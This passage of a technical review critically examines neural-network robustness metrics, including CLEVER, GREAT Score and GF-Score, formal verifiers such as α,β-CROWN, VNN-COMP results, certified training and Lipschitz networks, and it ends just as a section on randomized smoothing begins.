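High dimensions make this worse, because nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, practically every random point in a ball of radius 5 is more than 4.99 from the centre in straight-line distance. In Weng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet networks, the attacks changed the prediction at average distances of 0.19 to 0.84. CLEVER therefore measures slopes on copies of the image covered in faint noise, about 6 to 26 times as far from the original as the images that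 fooled the networks. It collects almost no information about the region closer to the original, where the prediction changes.

Some methods find the steepest slope with certainty, but they don't scale. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) encloses the maximum by splitting the region into smaller and smaller boxes and discarding those that can't contain it. Splitting a box with n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes, or about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, used an optimisation solver to find exact values for small networks. They divide earlier methods into proved upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant and heuristics without guarantees. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on another exact method, describes CLEVER as a heuristic, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep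 Learning* (2026), a review, presents it as a way of estimating the constant.

### Scores above known counterexamples

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on 11 networks, with three choices of target class for each. In the straight-line norm, this gives 33 pairs of averages. The average score should be below the average attack distance, and it was in 28 of them. These are the other five:

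| Network | Target class | CLEVER | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, bounded units | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| Digits, bounded units | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| Digits, bounded units | Second most likely | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| Digits, one hidden layer | Second most likely | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Second most likely | 0.599 | 0.262 |

In the last row, the average score is 2.3 times the average distance of counterexamples that an attack had already found.

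Bounded units, which stop an internal value from rising past a cap, were meant as a defence. The network with them had CLEVER scores 60 to 160 percent higher than the same network without the cap, depending on the target class, and Weng and colleagues took this as a sign that the defence works on digits. But the attack distances were 1 to 7 percent lower. The lower distances don't by themselves prove that the defence made the network weaker, because attack distances are only upper bounds. They do mean that the true average in the first row can't be above 2.349, so the score there is at least 0.96 too high. The network without the cap scored 1.257, so nearly half of the apparent improvement is error. A likely cause is that a unit at its cap has a gradient of zero, which hides how the network behaves elsewhere.

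### The dispute over gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients become useless to an attacker even though the decision boundary is no further from the input. The gradients may vanish, point the wrong way or be too noisy to follow. Masking, which was common among published defences in 2018, makes gradient-based attacks fail, so the model appears more robust than it is. Goodfellow argued in 2018 that masking also inflates CLEVER scores, even though CLEVER was meant to be independent of attacks.

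His main example starts with an ordinary, fragile network and adds a step that rounds every input value up to a multiple of 1/255. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so this step leaves normal images unchanged. But the network's output is now constant between those multiples, so the gradient at a random point is almost certainly zero. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and the network gets the highest possible score.

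Goodfellow anticipated the defence that the theorem behind CLEVER doesn't apply to a function with jumps, because such a function has no Lipschitz constant. He therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which gives the function a Lipschitz constant. Narrower ramps are steeper, and a random sample is less likely to land on one. CLEVER can then estimate a slope of zero for a function that is much steeper than the original network.

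His other examples don't involve a deliberate trick. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking every function they compute is either constant or full of tiny jumps. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, can get so close to one end that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the gradients have disappeared.

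Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied with a fix for the staircase. They round the image as usual when computing the output, but skip the rounding when computing the gradient. The rounded image is almost the same as the original, so the gradient of the network after the rounding step is a reasonable substitute for the missing one. Attackers had already used this method to get past defences of the same kind.

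They tested the fix on 100 images using DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. One defence reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG file.

| Target class | No defence | 3-bit colour | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19 to 28 percent instead of rising sharply, so the fix removes the false signal of high robustness. However, Weng and colleagues report only one average attack distance for each target class, not one for each defence, so readers can't check whether the new scores are right.

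The substitute gradient is also likely to cause errors, because it describes only the network behind the rounding step, not the whole system. Suppose a model has a single input, which a defence rounds down to a multiple of 0.125, and the network behind it has a slope of 1 and switches class at 0.1. An input of 0.124 becomes 0, where the gap is 0.1, so the corrected score is 0.1/1 = 0.1. But if the input rises by just 0.001, to 0.125, the rounded value also becomes 0.125 and the prediction changes, so the score is 100 times the true distance.

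Weng and colleagues also argue that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their own network processes its input. This is a fair limit, since a designer who has added a staircase will know to leave it out. The limit helps less when the masking comes from training or rounding errors, because there is no separate step to remove. Weng and colleagues take Goodfellow's concern to be about attackers who estimate gradients from a model's outputs, but his staircase argument uses exact gradients. On sigmoid units, they respond that CLEVER uses the model's raw outputs, before the final conversion to probabilities. This avoids the problem of a saturated last layer but not of saturated units in earlier layers.

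The reply's other extension is a second-order score, which uses the slope at the image itself and an estimate of the greatest curvature nearby. With gap γ, slope b and curvature a, the bound is:

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

For a gap of 2, a slope of 4 and a curvature of 16, the second-order score is (−4 + √80)/16 = 0.31. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average second-order scores were 0.026 for the second most likely class, 0.036 for a random class and 0.051 for the least likely class. The corresponding averages for ordinary CLEVER were 0.024, 0.049 and 0.057, so neither version was consistently higher. The second-order score doesn't address masking, because it still estimates the maximum curvature from a sample, and a staircase has zero curvature as well as zero slope almost everywhere.

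Weng and colleagues concluded that they had remedied Goodfellow's concerns. They did remedy his concern about a known, removable input step, at least for the gradients. But his more general objection that an estimate of a bound is not a bound still stands, and refining the sampling could not answer it.

### How GREAT Score works

GREAT Score needs no gradients. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed it as a measure of robustness over a whole distribution of images instead of a particular test set. An image generator stands in for the distribution. It turns a list of random numbers, called the latent input, into a picture of a requested class, so each picture comes with a label. The classifier then returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for every class. With c for the requested class, the score of one image x is:

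g(x) = √(π/2) · max{f_c(x) − the highest f_k(x) among the other classes, 0}

The GREAT Score is the average of g over the generated images. If the classifier gives the right class 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the image scores √(π/2) × (0.7 − 0.2), or about 0.63. A misclassified image scores zero, and the maximum score is √(π/2), about 1.25.

The method is fast because it takes one query per image. Li and colleagues used 500 images per model. Their run-time table implies a speed-up of roughly 450 to 1,800 times over AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, although they state a range of 800 to 2,000 in the text.

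They also prove how many images are enough. To get within ε of the average over all images that the generator could produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem asks for:

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε²

The theorem requires about 128,000 images to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95 percent probability. With 500 images, it guarantees only an error below 0.80. The proof also leaves out the factor of 1.25, and including it raises this bound to about 1.0, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.25. The theorem's bound is very loose, however. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result on averages of bounded quantities, gives an error of at most 0.076 for the same 500 images at the same probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 0.5 from one of 0.1, but not always 0.112 from 0.128. None of these figures includes the error that arises when the generator's images differ from real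 ones.

### Agreement with RobustBench

Li and colleagues compared their scores with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For 17 CIFAR-10 models, they report a rank correlation of 0.6618, which rises to 0.8971 after they calibrate how the models convert raw outputs into confidences.

The lower published rank correlation, 0.6618, doesn't match the GREAT Scores in the main results table. Those scores come from generated images and give a correlation of about 0.62. The scores on 500 real test images, listed in an appendix, give exactly 0.6618. The difference is small, but it matters because the use of generated images is the method's main novelty.

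The table shows how the uncalibrated and calibrated scores behave for four of the 17 models. Its last column is the average distance of the counterexamples that Carlini and Wagner's attack found.

| Model | RobustBench accuracy | GREAT Score | Calibrated | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, extra data | 82.32% | 0.507 | 1.216 | 1.859 |
| Gowal | 74.50% | 0.124 | 1.116 | 1.253 |
| Augustin 2020 | 72.91% | 0.569 | 1.199 | 1.285 |
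| Ding | 66.09% | 0.112 | 0.909 | 1.095 |

Augustin 2020 ranks second of the 17 models by GREAT Score but thirteenth on RobustBench. Its uncalibrated score is more than four times Gowal's, even though the two models have almost the same attack distance. The score measures confidence, and two models can be equally far from their decision boundaries but differ a lot in confidence.

Calibration tries to correct for this with a temperature, a number that divides the outputs before the conversion to confidences. A lower temperature makes the model more confident without changing any of its predictions. Li and colleagues searched for the temperature that made the GREAT Scores agree best with the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, in steps of 0.00001 between 0 and 2. They did this for four ways of converting the outputs, built from sigmoid and from softmax (a function that makes the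 confidences add up to 1), and got these rank correlations with RobustBench:

| Conversion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax | 0.90 |

"GREAT Score" makes the last conversion the default because it worked best, but it chooses both the temperature and the conversion using the same 17 models on which it reports the result. A fair test would tune the score on some models and rank others. With a different conversion, the same procedure would have ranked the models in closer to reverse order. Calibration also requires running the attack that the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

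On ImageNet, Li and colleagues ranked five models without calibration. Their table and text give a rank correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench, but the table's caption gives 0.9. With only five models, a score unrelated to robustness would reach 0.8 or more about 7 percent of the time. The comparison also mixes norms. The GREAT Score is supposed to bound changes in the straight-line (L2) norm, but RobustBench had no such ranking for ImageNet, so they used its ranking for the largest-coordinate (L∞) norm.

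### Is GREAT Score a certificate?

Li and colleagues state that g(x) is a certified radius for every generated image and that the GREAT Score is a certified lower bound on the average minimal adversarial distance, but this claim fails in a simple case.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the generator produces 0.25 if its latent input is negative and 0.75 otherwise. The classifier puts inputs below 0.5 in a lower class and all others in an upper class, always with full confidence, and it classifies both generated points correctly. Each point therefore scores 1.25, but is only 0.25 from the boundary. The score is five times that distance and is larger than the distance between any two inputs.

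The error is that the proof takes a limit that applies to shifts of the generator's latent input and applies it to shifts of the finished image. Li and colleagues derive the limit from a correct result about averages over normally distributed random noise. Shifting the noise by a distance v changes the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most √(2/π) · v, or about 0.8v. In GREAT Score, this noise is the latent input. In the version of the paper posted online, a leftover drafting note beside this step records that someone had modified the equations.

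In the example, the classifier's average confidence in the upper class starts at 50 percent. Shifting the latent input by 0.25 turns a few lower points into upper ones and raises the average to 60 percent, which is below the limit of 70. Shifting the generated points by 0.25 moves them to 0.5 and 1.0, both in the upper class, so the average rises to 100 percent and exceeds the limit. Replacing the jumps with very steep slopes would give nearly the same numbers, so the jumps don't cause the violation. The limit would hold if the noise were added to the image itself, as it is in randomized smoothing.

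Even then, the proof would have another gap. It adds the same change to every image and tracks the average margin, but an attacker can choose a different change for each image. The average can also stay above zero even if some predictions change.

The error is apparent without reading the proof, because GREAT Score uses only the classifier's confidences on the generated images. If the boundary in the example moved from 0.5 to 0.26, those confidences and the score would stay the same, but the lower point would be only 0.01 from the boundary. No formula that uses only these confidences can rule out such a change.

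Li and colleagues offer some evidence from real networks. For 20 generated images and one CIFAR-10 model, every g(x) was below the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack found, and the average scores of all 17 models were also below the average attack distances. But they left out models with zero accuracy under attack, for which a false certificate would be easiest to catch. In Weng and colleagues' tests, untargeted attacks on one undefended CIFAR-10 network succeeded at an average distance of 0.195. For the GREAT Score of such a network to be a valid bound, its average margin over the runner-up class would have to be below 0.16, and undefended networks usually have much larger margins.

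The calibrated scores contradict the claim even on the models that Li and colleagues selected. The first model in the table above, Rebuffi with extra data, had 87.2 percent accuracy on generated images under AutoAttack at a distance of 0.5. The other 12.8 percent were misclassified from the start or had a counterexample within 0.5, so their valid certified radii can't exceed 0.5. Even if every other image had the maximum radius of 1.25, the average could be at most 1.16, which is below the calibrated score of 1.216. The same calculation shows that the calibrated scores of 10 of the 17 models can't be averages of certified radii.

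Temperature explains how this can happen. As the temperature of an ordinary softmax falls towards zero, the model's confidence in its predicted class approaches 1. The GREAT Score then approaches 1.25 times the model's accuracy, regardless of where the model's decision boundaries are.

No published review or reply appears to discuss the faulty step. Li and colleagues list two main limitations: the method covers only the straight-line norm, and it depends on a good generator. Neither limitation concerns this step.

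### The audit of six face services

GREAT Score needs only black-box access to a model that returns its confidences, so Li and colleagues could use it on six online services that classify faces by gender. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups and took the gender labels from another classifier, so some labels may be wrong. The table gives each service's score by group.

| Service | Overall | With glasses | Without glasses | Young | Old |
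|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1.048 | 0.931 | 1.134 | 1.029 | 1.097 |
| ARSA | 0.953 | 0.739 | 1.082 | 0.958 | 1.033 |
| Luxand | 0.944 | 0.673 | 1.010 | 0.912 | 1.091 |
| DeepFace | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 0.774 | 0.979 |
| BetaFace | 0.783 | 0.547 | 0.973 | 0.662 | 0.950 |
| Inferdo | 0.580 | 0.458 | 0.669 | 0.487 | 0.707 |

Every service scored lower on faces with glasses, and lower on young faces than on old ones. These scores show that the services were less confident, or disagreed more often with the labels, on some groups than on others, which an auditor may well want to know. Without a valid certificate, the scores don't measure how much someone would have to alter a face to change the answer.

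Li and colleagues checked the scores for one service, DeepFace, by running an attack limited to 100 queries per image. Accuracy under attack was 65.8 percent for faces with glasses and 89.0 percent for those without, and 72.6 percent for young faces and 84.4 percent for old ones. In both comparisons, the group with the lower score also had the lower accuracy. This supports using the scores to compare groups within one service, where the model and its confidence scale stay the same.

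Comparing the services with one another is riskier, because a provider could raise its score by reporting more extreme percentages without making its model any harder to fool. A service that reports 80 percent for the correct gender and 20 percent for the other scores 0.75 on that face. If it reported 99 and 1 percent instead, it would score 1.23 with the same predictions and decision boundary.

### GF-Score and later versions

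*GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho) has since applied the idea to large language models, using the margin in scores for refusing a request. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) extends the original most directly. It calculates a separate GREAT Score for each class, because an average can hide a class that the model handles badly. It then summarises the differences with four measures: the gap between the best and worst class, a Gini coefficient (the usual measure of income inequality), the worst class's score, and the average minus a penalty for the gap.

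Cats were the lowest-scoring class in 13 of the same 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs were lowest in the other 4. Augustin 2020, for example, scored 0.652 on cars and 0.218 on cats. Per-class scores are useful even if read only as average margins, since a buyer who saw only the model's overall score of 0.488 would not guess how much its scores vary by class.

Whether more robust models treat the classes less equally depends on the measure, although Shah and colleagues conclude that they do. The gap between the best and worst classes tends to be larger in high-scoring models, partly because a model that scores about 0.1 on every class cannot have a large gap. The pattern reverses when the differences are measured relative to the average score. The five models with the highest GREAT Scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients in their results. On ImageNet, the gaps are also partly noise, because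 the test set has only 50 images per class. Under their formula, a bound that covers all 1,000 classes at once allows an error of up to 0.41 in each class's score.

GREAT Score's calibration needs no attacks. It uses the temperature at which the scores agree best with the models' ordinary accuracy, which RobustBench publishes. The paper reports that this raises the rank correlation with RobustBench on CIFAR-10 from 0.662 to 0.871. But the calibrated scores in its appendix give a rank correlation of only about 0.52, so by these figures calibration made the ranking worse. The paper also reports a perfect correlation for the five ImageNet models, which matches its table.

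GF-Score inherits the flaw in the original proof. Shah and colleagues treat each image's score as a certified lower bound, so they call each class's average certified too. Splitting the average by class is exact, but the scores being averaged are margins that haven't been proved to be lower bounds on distance.

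## Bounds proved from a network's weights

CLEVER and GREAT Score guarantee nothing because they rely on a network's behaviour at sampled points. The weights determine the output at every point, so a tester who has them can prove a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance, using exact solving, interval bounds, linear relaxation or known Lipschitz constants. Some of these bounds are much closer to the distance than others, even for a network with two neurons.

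### A network that never changes its answer

The network has one input x and computes

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It predicts one class if the output is positive and another class if not. The ReLU terms cancel, so the output is always 1, no change to x alters the prediction, and the distance is infinite. General-purpose methods treat the two terms as separate neurons, however, and some of them certify very little at x = 1.

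Interval bounds replace each value in the network with a range. If x can change by up to r, and r is at most 1, then x lies between 1 − r and 1 + r, and so does the output of each ReLU. The lowest output that these ranges allow combines the bottom of one range with the top of the other:

1 + (1 − r) − (1 + r) = 1 − 2r

This is positive only if r is below 0.5, so interval bounds certify only changes smaller than 0.5. Both neurons receive the same x, so the combination can't occur, but the ranges don't reflect this.

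A loose proof can therefore make the less robust model look more robust. For the network g(x) = x − 0.4, the input x = 1 is 0.6 from the decision boundary, and interval bounds certify that no smaller change to the input alters the prediction. Under interval bounds, g scores higher than f, even though no change to the input can alter f's prediction.

Linear relaxation keeps more information, because it bounds each neuron by two straight lines in x instead of two numbers. As long as r is at most 1, each ReLU equals x, so the terms cancel and the bound is exact. With larger changes, x can be negative, and the ReLU has a bend at zero. For r = 2, x runs from −1 to 3. The ReLU then lies below the line 0.75x + 0.75, which joins its values at the two ends, and above the line sx for any slope s from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for the added neuron and the upper line for the subtracted one gives

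f(x) ≥ 1 + sx − (0.75x + 0.75)

With s = 1, this bound falls to 0 at x = −1, so the proof narrowly fails. With s = 0.75, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25 everywhere, so the proof succeeds. Over all values of r, a slope of 1 certifies changes below 2, and the best slope certifies changes below 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Salman and colleagues found in 2019 that methods which relax one neuron at a time often certify a distance well below the true one, even with the best choice of lines.

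Branch and bound gets past this limit by splitting the problem into cases. If x is positive, both ReLUs equal x and the output is 1. If x is zero or negative, both ReLUs are 0 and the output is again 1. The two cases cover every input, so the certificate holds for changes of any size.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Feeding x into two neurons can stretch distances by a factor of √2 in the Euclidean norm, a ReLU never stretches them, and subtracting one neuron's output from the other's can stretch them by another factor of √2. The product is 2 and the output is 1 above the boundary, so the certified radius is 1/2, the same as with interval bounds, even though the network's real Lipschitz constant is zero.

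### Cost and reach

A ReLU network is linear once each neuron is fixed as on or off. An exact solver assigns a yes-or-no variable to each neuron that could be in either state, then searches the combinations for an input that changes the prediction. It returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists within a chosen distance of the original input. Repeating the search at other distances narrows down the exact distance to the nearest counterexample. With 30 undecided neurons, there can be about a billion combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, but De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

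Exact methods have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The 186 properties in the standard test originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 in less than two minutes each. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, though, and hard questions about them still often take longer than any reasonable time limit.

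Interval bounds are the fastest method. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and offsets b. If the incoming ranges have centres μ and half-widths r, the outgoing ranges have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. This takes two multiplications per layer instead of one, or about the time of two ordinary predictions, so network size is hardly a limit. But Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, note that the error grows exponentially with depth. On an ordinary deep network, the ranges soon become too wide to certify anything useful.

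Most leading verifiers combine linear relaxation with branch and bound. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which works roughly like this:

1. Bound every neuron by straight lines and combine the lines into a lower bound on the gap between the correct class and each rival.
2. Adjust the slopes of the lines to raise the bound, as in the example above.
3. If the bound is still not positive, pick an undecided neuron and split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
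4. Drop every case with a positive bound and keep splitting the others, until no case is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The verifier can also tighten the bounds by adding constraints that link several neurons. With unlimited time, the splitting would give an exact answer. In practice, the number of inputs certified depends on the time limit.

This approach works on much larger networks than exact solving alone. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 benchmark properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmark includes changes to a single pixel as well as changes to the whole image, so the result doesn't mean that VGG-16 is robust in general. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties on two small vision transformers, with two and three layers,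 for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value.

### Same networks, different verifiers

VNN-COMP, held annually since 2020, runs verifiers on the same networks and properties, using hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and each benchmark counted equally towards the total.

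α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points on the regular benchmarks, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", which means that they had AI write the program. It gave no incorrect answers on the regular benchmarks.

The table shows how many properties five of the tools proved on three image benchmarks.

| Verifier | CIFAR-100 (200 properties) | Tiny ImageNet (200) | Certified training (60) |
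|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 139 | 27 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 139 | 22 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 100 | 16 |
| NNV | 93 | 80 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 75 | 6 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN proved 44 percent more properties than PyRAT. Both verifiers were run on the same networks, so the difference does not measure the networks' robustness. If one company reported a certified score from α,β-CROWN and another reported one from PyRAT, the better score might only reflect the better verifier. The difference would be smaller on a full test set, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed this benchmark, left out images that a simple relaxation can certify. Whether NNV or PyRAT scores higher also depends on the benchmark, so no fixed correction could make their scores comparable.

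Even with a single verifier, it can be unclear which of two models is more robust. For the certified-training benchmark, Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a standard convolutional network, CNN-7, and for a wider version of it. They allowed 1,000 seconds per image and changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The certified accuracy was 66.04 percent for CNN-7 and 60.28 percent for the wider network, but the verifier ran out of time on 6.58 percent of the images for CNN-7 and 14.33 percent for the wider network. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.04 and 72.62 percent for CNN-7 and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for the wider network, so the wider network may be more robust.

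A verifier with a bug can err in the other direction and overstate a network's robustness. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers. Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that can be checked separately.

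### Training a network to suit the proof

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. Certified training instead computes bounds at every step and lowers the highest loss they allow, which produces weights that give tight bounds. Surprisingly, interval bounds work better for this purpose than more precise ones. De Palma attributes this to interval bounds changing more smoothly as the weights change.

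Training on interval bounds alone (IBP) severely restricts the network, so newer methods also use adversarial examples. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval-bound loss and the adversarial loss. Neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to check the trained network.

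CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, shows how much certified robustness these methods gain and how much accuracy they lose on unaltered images. The table gives its results for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, in percent, with changes to the images measured in the largest-coordinate norm. With ordinary training, the same network classifies 91.27 percent of unaltered images correctly.

| Training | Size | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
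|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

For IBP at 2/255, attacked and certified accuracy differ by only 0.11 points, so the verifier left almost no images undecided. But IBP lowers ordinary accuracy by 24 points. MTL-IBP lowers it by 12 points at 2/255 and by 37 points at 8/255, where it misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images.

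The adversarially trained network has a certified accuracy of about 0 percent, but it may still be robust. At 2/255, it could be robust on as many as 72.41 percent of images, while MTL-IBP could be robust on at most 67.69 percent. Nobody knows which network is more robust, because certified accuracy depends on both how robust a network is and how easily that robustness can be proved. The zeros are based on only the first ten test images, which Mao and colleagues tried to certify for up to 1,000 seconds each without success. If those ten were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26 percent.

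### What happened when researchers retuned the methods

Papers on certified training usually copy results for competing methods from earlier papers, even when the training schedule, verifier and time limit differ. For CTBench, a 2025 conference paper, Mao and colleagues reran six methods with one code base, one architecture and one verifier. They also fixed errors in how earlier code normalised values inside the network, and systematically tuned each method's settings.

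Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 combinations of method, data set and size. The older methods often gained the most, so the newer ones lost part of their lead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP shrank from 10.4 percentage points in the original papers to 8.4. At 8/255, it shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13, or 13 images out of 10,000. Some rankings also changed. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the older method CROWN-IBP moved from fifth place to third.

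The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3, all six networks were certifiably robust on 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and none was certifiably robust on 452. The ranking of the six methods therefore depends on the other 368 images.

CTBench still reports one setting per method, and the choice of setting affects the results. In CTBench, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 1.2 points higher than in the original paper, but its ordinary accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that researchers should compare the full range of trade-offs between the two accuracies. They ran 300 automated trials per method and benchmark, and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both accuracies.

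Kaulen and colleagues found that no method was best in every comparison. At small perturbation sizes, SABR was generally better for ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each of the four main methods they tested, including plain IBP from 2018, accounted for some of the best settings. The researchers conclude that progress at larger perturbation sizes has stalled.

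Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test images so that they could compare their results with earlier work. When they tuned on separate validation images, the trade-offs were worse in every case, although holding back a fifth of the training images may explain part of the drop.

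Checking the results also takes a long time. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The set of best trade-offs was the same under both limits, so comparing methods may not require the longer one.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A designer can avoid the verifier by building a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants usually far overestimates the true constant. A Lipschitz network instead uses layers that cannot stretch distances. Many such layers multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the input and so preserves straight-line distances. Each layer, and therefore the whole network, then has a constant of 1.

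An input's certified radius is the gap between the two highest outputs divided by √2, because a change of length 1 in the outputs can alter the gap by at most √2. A gap of 0.2, for example, certifies a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255, which is a common test size. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this takes no more computation than one ordinary prediction. A verifier may need 1,000 seconds for the same image and still fail. But the method can't certify a model already trained in the usual way, because the guarantee comes from the network's design.

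The design also limits what the network can learn. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, underfitted even small data sets and did badly on ImageNet. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no simple Lipschitz limit, so designers have had to do without it.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach up to 2 billion parameters. It used less computation to keep matrices orthogonal during training, and it replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with an operation that shifts some of the values sideways or up and down. This shift leaves distances unchanged because it moves values without altering them.

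Differences between verifiers don't affect certified scores for these networks, but which network scores higher still depends on the chosen perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 without extra training data, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt scores 73.2 percent at 36/255, compared with 71.2 percent for the 64-million-parameter version. At 108/255, the larger version scores 43.3 percent and the smaller one 45.9 percent, both below the 49.0 percent of an older network called AOL.

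### The best certified accuracies

The table gives leading results from 2026 next to earlier results, in percent. The largest-coordinate results come from Ladner and colleagues, and the straight-line results from Hu and colleagues.

| Data | Norm and size | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Largest-coordinate, 2/255 | 66.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
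| CIFAR-10 | Largest-coordinate, 8/255 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line, 36/255 | 81.7 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet | Straight-line, 36/255 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | Straight-line, 1 | 22.4 | 41.0 | 14.2 |

The first two rows are for MTL-IBP on CNN-7, and the earlier figures are CTBench's for the same method and architecture. Better tuning probably explains much of the gain at 2/255, but Ladner and colleagues also used a different verifier, so some of the improvement may come from better proofs. At 8/255, 35.5 percent is a leading result only among networks trained with interval bounds, since Zhang and colleagues had reached about 40 percent in 2022 with a Lipschitz network designed for the largest-coordinate norm.

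The CIFAR-10 rows for different norms can't be compared with each other. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 111/255, three times the size in the third row.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each perturbation size, so no single model achieves both results. At 36/255, LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, leads BRONet, a 2025 Lipschitz network with 86 million, by only half a point. BRONet was trained with computer-generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. At a perturbation size of 1, the gain is 8 points, but the network misclassifies 59 percent of unaltered images.

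## Randomized smoothing and the average certified radius

The proofs in the previous section require a network's weights and get slower or looser as the network grows. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input, requires only the model's predictions and works for a model of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. Many later papers summarize their results with one number, the average certified radius, but Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this metric.

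### The smoothed classifier and its radius

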